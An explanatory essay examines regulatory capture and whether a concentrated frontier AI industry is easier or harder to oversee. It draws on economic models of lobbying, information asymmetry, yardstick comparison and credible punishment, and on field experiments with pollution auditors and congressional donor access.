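# Regulatory capture and firms too big to regulate in a concentrated AI industry

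## What regulatory capture is, and why the number of AI firms matters

A handful of companies make the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, and Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk and now owned by SpaceX) rank with them on some measures. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Governments have begun to write rules for these companies and investigate them, and the number of companies affects how well the rules and investigations can work.

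If there were only four frontier AI developers, a government agency could place inspectors in every company and read every safety report closely. Forty would stretch its staff, and a careless firm could go unnoticed for longer. But each of the four would probably be richer, better connected and harder to do without than any of the forty, and a government that relies on four suppliers may hesitate to punish one of them. People in the debate often call this worry "regulatory capture" or "too big to regulate", and they use both terms loosely.

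### Regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that no company asked for is therefore an ordinary policy failure. It is also not capture if a company persuades a legislator to fix a badly drafted clause and the change serves the public. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, since companies have technical knowledge that governments lack.

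In public debate, people often use the word more narrowly, for established firms that welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. That idea goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory and recurs in the AI debate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes incumbents who promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet them. When the largest companies discussed slowing AI development in the autumn of 2026, critics told Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that a slowdown could entrench the leading labs just as others were trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the big companies' call for an antitrust exemption as a ruse.

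The two-part definition also covers rules that are too weak, never pass, or go unenforced. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared these outcomes. Whether a company lobbies for or against regulation is therefore very weak evidence of attempted capture, since a developer could be attempting it by asking for a strict law or for no law at all.

Both halves of the test are hard to apply. The same experts named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation, some of which conflict. An exemption for models that anyone can download looks like capture to someone who ranks safety first, but like sound policy to someone who ranks competition first. Causation is also hard to establish, because most contact between companies and officials happens in private.

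*Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and information asymmetry, where the firm knows more about its product and its risks than the regulator does. Only the concentration of resources depends directly on the number of firms. At the present speed of development, an agency would find forty developers at least as hard to understand as four.

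### Four meanings of "too big to regulate"

Strictly, a firm is too big to regulate when its regulator cannot credibly threaten penalties or suspension because using them would do too much harm to the public or the government. In practice, people use the phrase to mean any of four things: the firm's collapse would do great damage, punishing it would do great damage, nobody outside the firm knows enough to judge it, or it has too much political influence to confront. These claims have different causes, and only some are about size.

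The damage from a firm's collapse depends mostly on its size. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), an estimate of which developers use the world's AI chips. If OpenAI failed, its users could move to another chatbot within a day, but the companies that built data centers to serve it could not adjust as quickly. This is the older idea of a firm that is too big to fail, one whose collapse would do so much harm that people expect the government to rescue it. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, writes that a bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, so a wave of failures might leave regulators with fewer and larger companies.

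The cost of punishment depends on substitutes. If a hospital system runs on one company's model and no other model can do the job, suspending the company hurts the hospital, whatever the company's revenue. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, gives a clean example in gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts. When the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to that input's share of total cost:

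∂ ln C / ∂ ln pᵢ = θᵢ

Here C is the unit cost of the product, pᵢ the price of the input and θᵢ its cost share. For gallium in a chip, θᵢ is close to zero, so even a large rise in its price barely changes C. But a cut in supply matters a great deal, because the chip can't be made without gallium. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States. So a supplier can account for very little spending and still be impossible to cut off. Conversely, a government could suspend a very large firm with tolerable disruption if three rivals sold something nearly as good.

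A regulator also depends less on a firm for knowledge when it can get expertise elsewhere. When several developers work at a similar level, the regulator can judge one firm's costs or safety against the others', a method called yardstick comparison. If one developer is far ahead of the rest, the regulator has nothing to compare it to, even if that developer employs only a few hundred people.

A firm's political influence tends to grow with its size, because revenue pays for lobbyists and investment brings jobs to legislators' districts. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm with market power can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, and that the influence then protects the market power. Small firms can still lobby together through a trade association, so dividing an industry among many firms weakens this kind of influence without ending it.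 A company of modest size can also gain influence if officials come to see it as an irreplaceable national asset.

These differences matter when choosing a remedy. Breaking up a company makes its collapse less dangerous, but if its customers still have nowhere else to go, suspending it does as much harm as before. A government that buys from two suppliers can punish one with less disruption, even though neither company becomes smaller.

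### How concentrated the frontier is in late 2026

Economists usually measure concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for most of an industry's output or capability, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The index is the sum of squared market shares multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Four equal firms score 2,500 and forty equal firms score 250. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculated or collected scores for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026:

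| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that public concern focuses on the least concentrated layer of the industry. Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines do look far more like monopolies than model developers do. But the figure for models, which Akimitsu calls a snapshot from a single platform, is weak evidence. It comes from OpenRouter, a service software developers use to send requests to many competing models, and it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

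Other market definitions give much higher scores. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* implies an HHI of at least 3,960 among startups, which excludes Google and Meta, even if the two companies split their share evenly. Computing power falls in between. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceX's. If those five are treated as the whole frontier, the HHI is about 2,200, the equivalent of four and a half equal firms. The estimates are rough (DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million) and omit Chinese developers. For a regulator worried about dangerous new capabilities, computing power is still a better guide than usage because it affects who can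 build the next model.

The developers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies that include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google is therefore both a rival and a supplier. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments can therefore also seek information about what developers are doing from their suppliers, but these are even larger companies, and they control access to that information.

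Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index of capability, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

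### Whether the concentration will last

The AI industry may stay concentrated because training a frontier model is expensive but answering each additional question is cheap, so a single firm might serve the whole market at lower cost than two. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly and write the condition as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given output, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two firms' portions of the total output Q. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have applied this idea to AI, adding that popular products collect more user data, which improves the products and attracts more users. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) were more cautious. They found fierce competition at the time, with 16 labs already past the original GPT-4, but thought economies of scale could later tip the market toward a few firms.

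In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a *Minnesota Law Review* essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this forecast. They accept that only about four firms are at the frontier, but argue mainly that followers can train slightly weaker models for far less money. This is because capability grows slowly with training compute, and better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train; about a year and a half later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, excluding research costs. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matters little because progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. They consider training costs modest relative to revenue. A frontier model costs about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than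 $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

The argument about followers has held up well, and the best open-weight model now trails by less than the assumed six months. The argument about cost is weaker. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's 2025 compute budget was roughly a third of its $50 billion commitment for 2026, and about half of the computing power went to research and training. That is something like $8 billion for development in one year, much more than the price of a single training run. A company that wants to be first has to pay most of this bill, which a follower can avoid.

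Frequent changes in which AI lab leads can also mislead, because the group of top labs has hardly changed. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) traces the lead from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic within months, with OpenAI closing in again by April. Yet the top four labs in Korinek and Vipra's November 2024 ranking were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, the same four that Goldstein and Salib name in 2026.

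In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) considers the market structure unsettled and sketches four futures. They range from falling costs that let many companies catch up to a market where each generation of models needs more capital than the last. Concentration could also return further down the supply chain, and in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) warns of a monopoly or oligopoly in the assistants that act on people's behalf.

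Oversight depends a good deal on how far other firms trail the leaders. If they stay three to six months behind, a regulator has few companies to watch while a capability is new and many soon afterwards, some of them abroad. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Fast followers make each leader easier to replace, and therefore easier to punish, but they also shorten the period in which watching a handful of firms is enough.

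### The overseers

No single body oversees these companies. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces both the AI Act and competition law. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs export controls and houses the standards agency NIST, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department share antitrust enforcement, and the states pass and enforce their own laws. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models, and the Competition and Markets Authority has reviewed the market for them. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI supply chain. Competition officials would generally prefer more firms, while a safety agency with a small staff might prefer to oversee fewer.

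### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a concentrated industry is easier to oversee because an agency can spend more inspection hours on each firm and learn its habits. If this is right, regulators of concentrated industries should catch more faults before an accident, including faults firms had not reported, than regulators of fragmented ones. They should also penalize large firms as readily as small ones for the same offence.

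The rival hypothesis is that a few large firms can more easily capture their regulator. Each has more to gain from a favorable rule, and officials depend on the same few companies for information and perhaps for their next job. Evidence for this would include officials treating the largest firms more leniently for the same conduct, moving rules closer to a company's requests without any new public reason, and dropping penalties because the public has no alternative supplier.

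Some common observations support neither hypothesis. Heavy lobbying shows that companies are trying to influence regulators, but capture requires that they succeed. A leading developer might support strict rules out of real concern or to burden rivals, and telling these motives apart requires looking at what the rules do once they are in force. Both hypotheses can also be true of the same industry, because monitoring a company and punishing it are different tasks. An agency might know a great deal about four developers and still be unable to suspend any of them, so evidence that it inspects them well doesn't show that its penalties are credible.

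## What economic models predict when regulated firms are few

Economists have modeled parts of both hypotheses, mostly with railroads, utilities and oil refiners in mind. The models' predictions differ because the models cover different steps of regulation: organizing a lobby, winning a favorable rule, learning what a firm is doing, and punishing it.

### Why small groups lobby more easily

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why some industries lobby and others don't. A favorable rule benefits every firm in an industry, including firms that did nothing to obtain it, so each would rather let the others pay. Olson assumed that firms pursue their own profit and decide independently. Such a firm will pay for a whole campaign by itself only if its share of the benefit is large enough:

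Fᵢ > C / V

Here Fᵢ is firm i's share of the industry's gain, C the cost of the campaign and V the total gain.

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost AI developers $10 billion, and a $50 million campaign would cut its chance of passing by five percentage points. The campaign would then save the industry $500 million on average. With four equal firms, each gains $125 million, so any of them would pay for the campaign alone. With forty, each gains $12.5 million, so none would.

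In this example, a company breaks even if it receives 10% of the benefit. If the benefit were divided in proportion to computing power, SpaceX, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, would be right at that threshold. The size of the largest firm matters more than the number of firms. A company with 30% of the benefit would gain $150 million and would pay for the campaign even if 39 small rivals contributed nothing. Olson expected unequal groups to be more likely to act, with the largest member paying more than its share.

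Forty equal firms could still lobby if five of them split the cost, since each of the five would pay $10 million to gain $12.5 million. But someone has to organize the five, and every firm would rather be among the 35 that pay nothing. Olson thought that the outcome in middle-sized groups was impossible to predict, and that very large groups organize only when members get something outsiders don't, such as the statistics and technical advice that trade associations provide. Even four firms may hold back for a while, each hoping another will pay.

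Millions of people would each gain a little from the safety rule, so they have almost no reason to campaign for it. Olson therefore expected small industries to win tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of a much larger public. *Law Proofing the Future* applies the same reasoning to AI and predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them.

Olson did not think business as a whole had this advantage, because it is a large group with divided interests. On questions that split the country, an industry also faces opposition from unions, professional bodies and other organized groups. If that is right, AI developers should have the most influence over obscure technical provisions and the least over issues that already have organized campaigners, such as children's safety.

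### Why industries cannot buy everything they want

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler asked what an industry gets for its money, which Olson's theory doesn't explain. He concluded that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, giving politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions in return. The idea grew out of an earlier study of electric utilities with Claire Friedland, in which they found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022).

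An industry can ask for subsidies, price controls or restrictions on substitute products, but Stigler expected most to seek limits on new competitors. Such limits protect existing firms, while a cash subsidy attracts new firms wanting a share. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

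Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation, but he called this only "plausible". His closest test used the dates when American states began licensing 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. When he pooled the occupations, those whose members were concentrated in large cities tended to get licensing earlier, while the relative size of the occupation had no significant effect. This fits the idea that groups do better when they can organize easily. But the results for individual occupations were mostly weak, and barbers in the same city are still separate businesses, so the test doesn't show that an industry with fewer firms has more influence.

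Some of Stigler's evidence even suggests that having many firms can be a political advantage. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Small firms had more political influence than their share of the market would suggest. An industry of four companies can offer politicians a lot of money but may bring them few votes unless its suppliers and customers join in.

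In Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and used it to show why no industry gets everything. A regulator sets a price p to maximize political support M. Support rises with the industry's profit π and falls with the price that customers pay. The regulator's best choice satisfies:

M_π × f_p = −M_p

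M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, f_p is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and −M_p is the support lost among customers from that higher price. At the price that maximizes profit, f_p is zero. A small cut from that price barely reduces profit but gains support among customers, so even a regulator who cares a great deal about the industry's support will set the price below the monopoly level.

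The same argument applies when officials set the strictness of a safety rule instead of a price. Officials who want industry support would weaken the rule until any further weakening would lose them as much support from the public as it gained them from the companies. A compromise is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is independent, because a captured regulator would also compromise.

Peltzman expected politicians to gain most from regulating monopolies and highly competitive industries, and least from regulating the industries in between. When a few firms compete, the price is often already between the monopoly price and the competitive one, so moving it to the politically best level wins little support. This prediction applies poorly to AI safety because competition may lower the price of using a model without making the model less dangerous.

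Peltzman's predictions about growth apply better to AI. He noted that new regulation often followed rapid growth, as in electricity and telephones early in the twentieth century and in automobiles and drugs in the 1960s. He also expected regulation to lean toward consumers in an expansion and toward producers in a depression. If AI follows that pattern, politicians will be most willing to impose costs on developers during a boom and may relax the rules if revenue collapses.

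### Capture by keeping quiet

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole focus on information asymmetry, which Stigler and Peltzman say little about. Their 1988 working paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, published as an article in 1991, models three parties: a firm, an agency that investigates it, and a legislature that relies on the agency's reports. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but the agency only sometimes finds out. If costs are low and the legislature doesn't know it, the firm can collect payments meant for a high-cost firm and keep the difference. The agency can help the firm by claiming to have found nothing.

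The firm can reward this silence with a future job, friendly relations or an end to public criticism. All of these are less efficient than cash, so a dollar of benefit to the official costs the firm more than a dollar. To keep the agency honest, the legislature must make an informative report worth at least R to it:

R = Φ / (1 + λ)

Φ is what the firm gains from silence, and λ is the extra cost of giving the agency a dollar's worth of benefit. If silence is worth $100 million to the firm and it must spend four dollars to give the agency one dollar of benefit, honest reporting must be worth $25 million to the agency.

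Few legislatures would pay officials on that scale, so the other remedy is to reduce Φ. Laffont and Tirole's legislature does this by letting the firm keep less of any cost savings. The firm then gains less by hiding that its costs are low, but it also has less reason to become efficient. In AI oversight, a similar remedy might be to attach moderate consequences to many findings, so that no single report is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer.

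Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that the agency's evidence is clear, so the agency can hide a finding but can't invent or distort one. But tests of AI models often leave room for interpretation, so an official could obscure a worrying result by describing it mildly. The model also treats the legislature as acting in the public interest, which they admit is an oversimplification.

The theory models a single firm, or an industry that acts as one, so it makes no direct prediction about the number of firms. Two parts of it suggest opposite effects of having few firms. A few firms can organize rewards for officials more easily, which lowers λ. But an agency that divides its investigation budget among fewer firms is more likely to learn the truth about each, and if the legislature rewards it for reporting, it will pass on what it learns to those who can use it.

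### Comparing firms with one another

A regulator can also get around a firm's secrecy by studying the firm's peers. The economist Andrei Shleifer worked out the theory of yardstick comparison in 1985 for utilities that are each a monopoly in their own area. If a regulator sets each utility's price at that utility's own costs, the utility gains nothing by cutting them. Shleifer proposed basing the price on everyone else's costs:

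pᵢ = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of firms and costs are per unit of output. A separate payment covers what comparable firms spend to become more efficient. A utility keeps the savings if it cuts its costs and loses money if it lets them rise. The regulator doesn't need to know how cheaply a firm could operate. Britain's water regulator has relied on comparisons of this kind.

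In the basic model, two identical firms are enough. The case for having more comes from the model's assumptions. The firms must be comparable, or the regulator must be able to adjust for their differences. They must also not coordinate, because if all the utilities kept their costs high, they would all receive high prices. Shleifer also stressed that the regulator must be prepared to let an inefficient firm go bankrupt, a commitment that is hard to keep.

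When there are fewer firms, an agency can inspect each one more closely but has fewer others to compare it with. Suppose an agency has 60 inspectors. With 20 firms, it can assign three inspectors to each and compare each firm with 19 others. With four firms, it can assign 15 inspectors to each but compare each firm with only three others.

The loss of comparisons matters most when the regulator doesn't know what is normal. Suppose firms' incident rates follow a bell curve around a common average, and the regulator can judge a firm only against the others. At the conventional 5% threshold, a firm would stand out from 19 peers if its rate were about 2.2 standard deviations from their average, but it would have to be about five standard deviations away to stand out from three, so a developer with a fairly bad record could easily pass as ordinary.

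Twelve extra inspectors might make up for this by reading internal messages or watching tests, and they could find an incident that the firm had left out of its figures. But they may come to accept a practice as unavoidable if every company follows it. Neither method works well when every firm has the same flaw, which could well happen when developers train their models in similar ways.

### Threats that would hurt the public

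Detecting a violation is of limited use if the firm expects no penalty. Suppose that suspending a developer after a violation would avert $5 billion of harm. The agency has good reason to suspend it if customers can move to rivals and the disruption costs only $0.5 billion. But if hospitals, banks and government offices depend on the developer and the disruption costs $8 billion, suspension would leave the public $3 billion worse off.

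A developer that knows these figures can predict whether the regulator will suspend it. It will take the threat seriously when the disruption would be small and ignore it when the disruption would be large, whatever powers the law gives the regulator. Economists call this a commitment problem. The regulator would do better if it could commit in advance to suspending firms that break the rules, because firms would then obey and it would rarely have to suspend any.

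The firm's choice also shows how inspection and punishment depend on each other. It will comply if:

d × u × L > G

Here d is the chance that the agency detects a violation, u the chance that it then uses the penalty, L the firm's loss from the penalty and G its gain from the violation. For example, a violation might be worth $1 billion to a firm that would lose $3 billion if suspended. If the agency detects half of all violations and always suspends the firm when it detects one, the expected loss is $1.5 billion and the firm complies. If u is zero, the expected loss is zero no matter how many inspectors the agency hires.

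Rivals can replace a suspended firm more easily when there are more of them. If one of four equal firms were suspended, each of the other three would have to take on a third more business, compared with less than 3% more if there were forty firms. AI developers would be limited by computing power, which a company can't quickly expand by a third. Having more firms doesn't help if they all break the same rule, because suspending all forty would be as disruptive as suspending all four.

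An agency can partly solve this problem with narrower penalties. If it stops a developer from releasing new models but leaves existing ones running, the disruption might fall from $8 billion to $1 billion. That threat would be credible if most of the danger came from the new models. A regulator might also accept a $3 billion loss once to convince other firms that it will act, if it expects this to prevent more than $3 billion of later harm. Officials may decide against this if they will be blamed for the disruption and will leave office before the benefits arrive.

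The same problem arises when a firm is too big to fail, because investors won't believe a promise not to rescue it. The firm can then take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and bank rescues are the standard example.

### When dealing with a few firms helps

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because there are few frontier developers, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a massive near-term increase in the state's capacity. Ball also expects other companies to copy the leaders' practices. Both are reasons to concentrate on the frontier. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies authorized and overseen by government, rather than government inspectors, would certify developers that volunteer.

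In a small industry, the same companies and officials also deal with each other year after year. Suppose a developer could save $100 million by hiding a problem, but would lose $30 million a year to slower approvals and extra inspections if officials found out. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth $300 million today, so the developer should be honest if it thinks the chance of discovery is greater than one in three. A company that expects to deal with the agency only once has much less to lose.

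But long relationships can support corrupt bargains as well as honest ones. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes how a firm may prefer to influence regulators through the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it regulates, instead of through secret bribes. Only the official who takes a bribe sees it, while everyone still at the agency can see a lenient colleague rewarded with a well-paid job at the firm. De Chiara and Schwarz find that allowing such moves only after certain reports by the regulator usually works better than banning them all. Ideally, an official could take the job after a tough report but not after a lenient one.

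Small groups can also police themselves more easily. Olson argued that members are more likely to contribute to a common goal when the others would notice if they stopped. If four developers shared an interest in avoiding a public disaster, they would quickly see that one of them had dropped a safety commitment, and could respond. The change might attract little attention among forty developers. But this visibility also helps four firms agree to disclose as little as possible, since each would know if another disclosed more, so whether it improves safety depends on what the firms have agreed to do.

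### Favoring large firms without being captured

Large, established firms can get faster approval than newcomers without any company influencing the regulator, although critics often see the difference as a sign of capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed this in 2004 with a model of a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, that must decide when it knows enough to approve a product. Approving a harmful drug is hard to undo and damages the agency's reputation, but patients press for access while it waits. Such a regulator may reasonably move faster for a company whose work it knows well. It may also approve the first treatment for a disease faster than the fifth, because patients are more desperate for the first.

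Several kinds of evidence could help tell this apart from capture:

- If familiarity explains the faster approvals, borderline products from large firms should cause no more harm than borderline products from newcomers. More harm would suggest that the regulator had lowered its standards for large firms.
- A regulator that learns should become stricter with a company after discovering that it concealed a problem. A captured one might carry on as before.
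- A small company with a long, clean record should receive the same treatment as a large company with a similar record. If lobbying or the hiring of former officials predicts leniency better than the record does, capture becomes more likely.

With only a handful of frontier developers, regulators may never make enough decisions for a reliable statistical test. Written reasons for each decision would be more useful, especially if officials had to record them before they knew how the product turned out. Regulators' familiarity with established firms can also harm competition without any capture, because newcomers that wait longer for approval may run out of money before they get it.

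### Firms that lobby against each other

Olson's calculation assumes that the firms want the same thing. If the safety rule in the first illustration would hurt two of the four developers and help the other two by the same amount, each side might pay for a $50 million campaign, and the rule's chances might not change. Officials would at least hear two sets of arguments, each from people who understood the technology and had a reason to expose the other side's mistakes. Having few firms can therefore be an advantage when their interests conflict, since forty firms with the same disagreement might be too scattered to present either case.

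Stigler found signs of such a contest in the limits that American states placed on truck weights in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their business. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railroad stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station, and so did not compete with the railroad, could carry 14,000. But farmers also used trucks, and states with more trucks on farms tended to allow heavier loads. So did states where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. These factors and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

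Laffont and Tirole use the example of a polluting firm and its neighbors to show that opposing pressures do not always cancel out. The firm wants the agency to stay quiet about its costs when they are low, so that it can keep collecting generous payments. The neighbors want the agency to stay quiet when costs are high, because a poorly informed legislature will then order less production, and so less pollution. The legislature adjusts its rules to limit both temptations, and as a result, better-organized neighbors increase the firm's profit. This result assumes that the government needs the firm to keep operating. If the government could shut the firm down, better-organized neighbors might hurt the firm.

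Rival AI developers could likewise disagree about open-weight models but all want weaker disclosure rules. Their rivalry protects the public only on issues where they disagree, and only if at least one side benefits from revealing the facts.

| Mechanism | Number of firms that makes oversight easier | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a lobby | More | The firms want the same rule and the public is not organized |
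| Buying favorable regulation | More, by conjecture | The industry has no organized opponents |
| Balancing industry and public support | No clear direction | Price regulation wins politicians least support when a few firms already compete |
| Hiding information | Unclear | Fewer firms help if closer scrutiny outweighs the greater ease of rewarding officials |
| Yardstick comparison | More | The firms are comparable and do not coordinate |
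| Inspection | Fewer | The agency keeps the same number of inspectors |
| Repeated dealing | Fewer | Officials reward honesty and do not expect jobs in return for leniency |
| Credible punishment | More | Rivals can take over the customers and have not broken the same rule |
| Learning from track records | No clear direction | Familiar firms get faster decisions, with or without capture |
| Lobbying by opposed firms | Fewer | The firms disagree and at least one gains from revealing the facts |

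## What experiments and natural experiments show about access, auditors and mergers

Researchers have tested several of these mechanisms in other fields, usually one at a time. The clearest evidence comes from two field experiments. One randomized which polluting plants got a new kind of auditor, and the other randomized which congressional offices learned that their visitors were donors. Studies of mergers and patent examiners rely on events that the researchers did not control, so other explanations are harder to rule out. Britain's water industry offers a different kind of evidence, because merger law there requires officials to estimate what a regulator loses when it has one fewer company to compare.

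### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator with few inspectors often delegates part of the checking to the regulated firm, or to an auditor the firm chooses or pays, who then has a reason to please the firm. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit with readings from three visits, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, the written rules barred an auditor from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify anyone who filed false reports.

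These safeguards did not keep the auditors honest. At plants under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates in boiler smoke were above the legal limit. When engineering colleges measured the same plants soon afterwards, 59% were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

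The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things about the auditor's position:

| Change | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Evidence that it worked by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors to plants | A plant cannot shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | None |
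| Fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool | Income no longer depends on the result, and the fee covers the work | None |
| Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings | A false report may come to light | Tentative: after a repeat measurement at one client, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system |
| From the second year, higher pay for accurate auditors (52,500 rupees for the best half, 35,000 for the worst quarter) | Honesty pays directly | Moderate: reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |

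Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. But false reporting did not disappear. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

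Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The evidence on the bonus comes from its timing. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but something else could have changed then too. Duflo and colleagues think most of the changes would have failed alone. Auditors could collect a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if plants kept choosing their auditors.

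Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audit. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

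Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the most severe penalties. When the regulator acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits raised the chance of detection, but plants cleaned up little unless a severe penalty was already likely. Better auditing would therefore do much less to restrain a company that is too important for its regulator to punish.

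The same conflict of interest should arise for AI companies' outside auditors, and having few developers probably makes it worse. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants a year, so it could withstand losing one client. If there were only four developers to audit, losing one would mean losing a quarter of the market. Paying auditors from a central pool would remove that threat.

Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and any of them could measure smoke with standard equipment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to AI evaluators. Repeat checks are also less conclusive for AI, because two competent evaluators can disagree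 about what a test result means, whereas a smoke reading is either over the limit or under it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat package cost $1,300 per plant, including the plant's own spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of $7,300. But they followed it for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with auditors.

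### Whether donations buy meetings

A company that wants to influence officials directly first needs a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donations help to get one. A political organization, CREDO, asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. Only some offices, chosen at random, were told in the request that the attendees were donors. The people and the cause were the same, so any systematic difference in the replies must come from what the offices were told.

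According to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog, 12.5% of congressional offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available when the request described the attendees as donors, compared with 2.4% when the offices thought they were ordinary constituents. The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the two groups together produced only about a dozen meetings at this level.

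Kalla and Broockman point out in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that the donors were not rich or well known, and infer that large donors get a hearing even more easily. The experiment doesn't show why offices preferred donors. In an interview quoted by ThinkProgress, Kalla and Broockman said that officials might hope to raise money from donors, but might also expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote.

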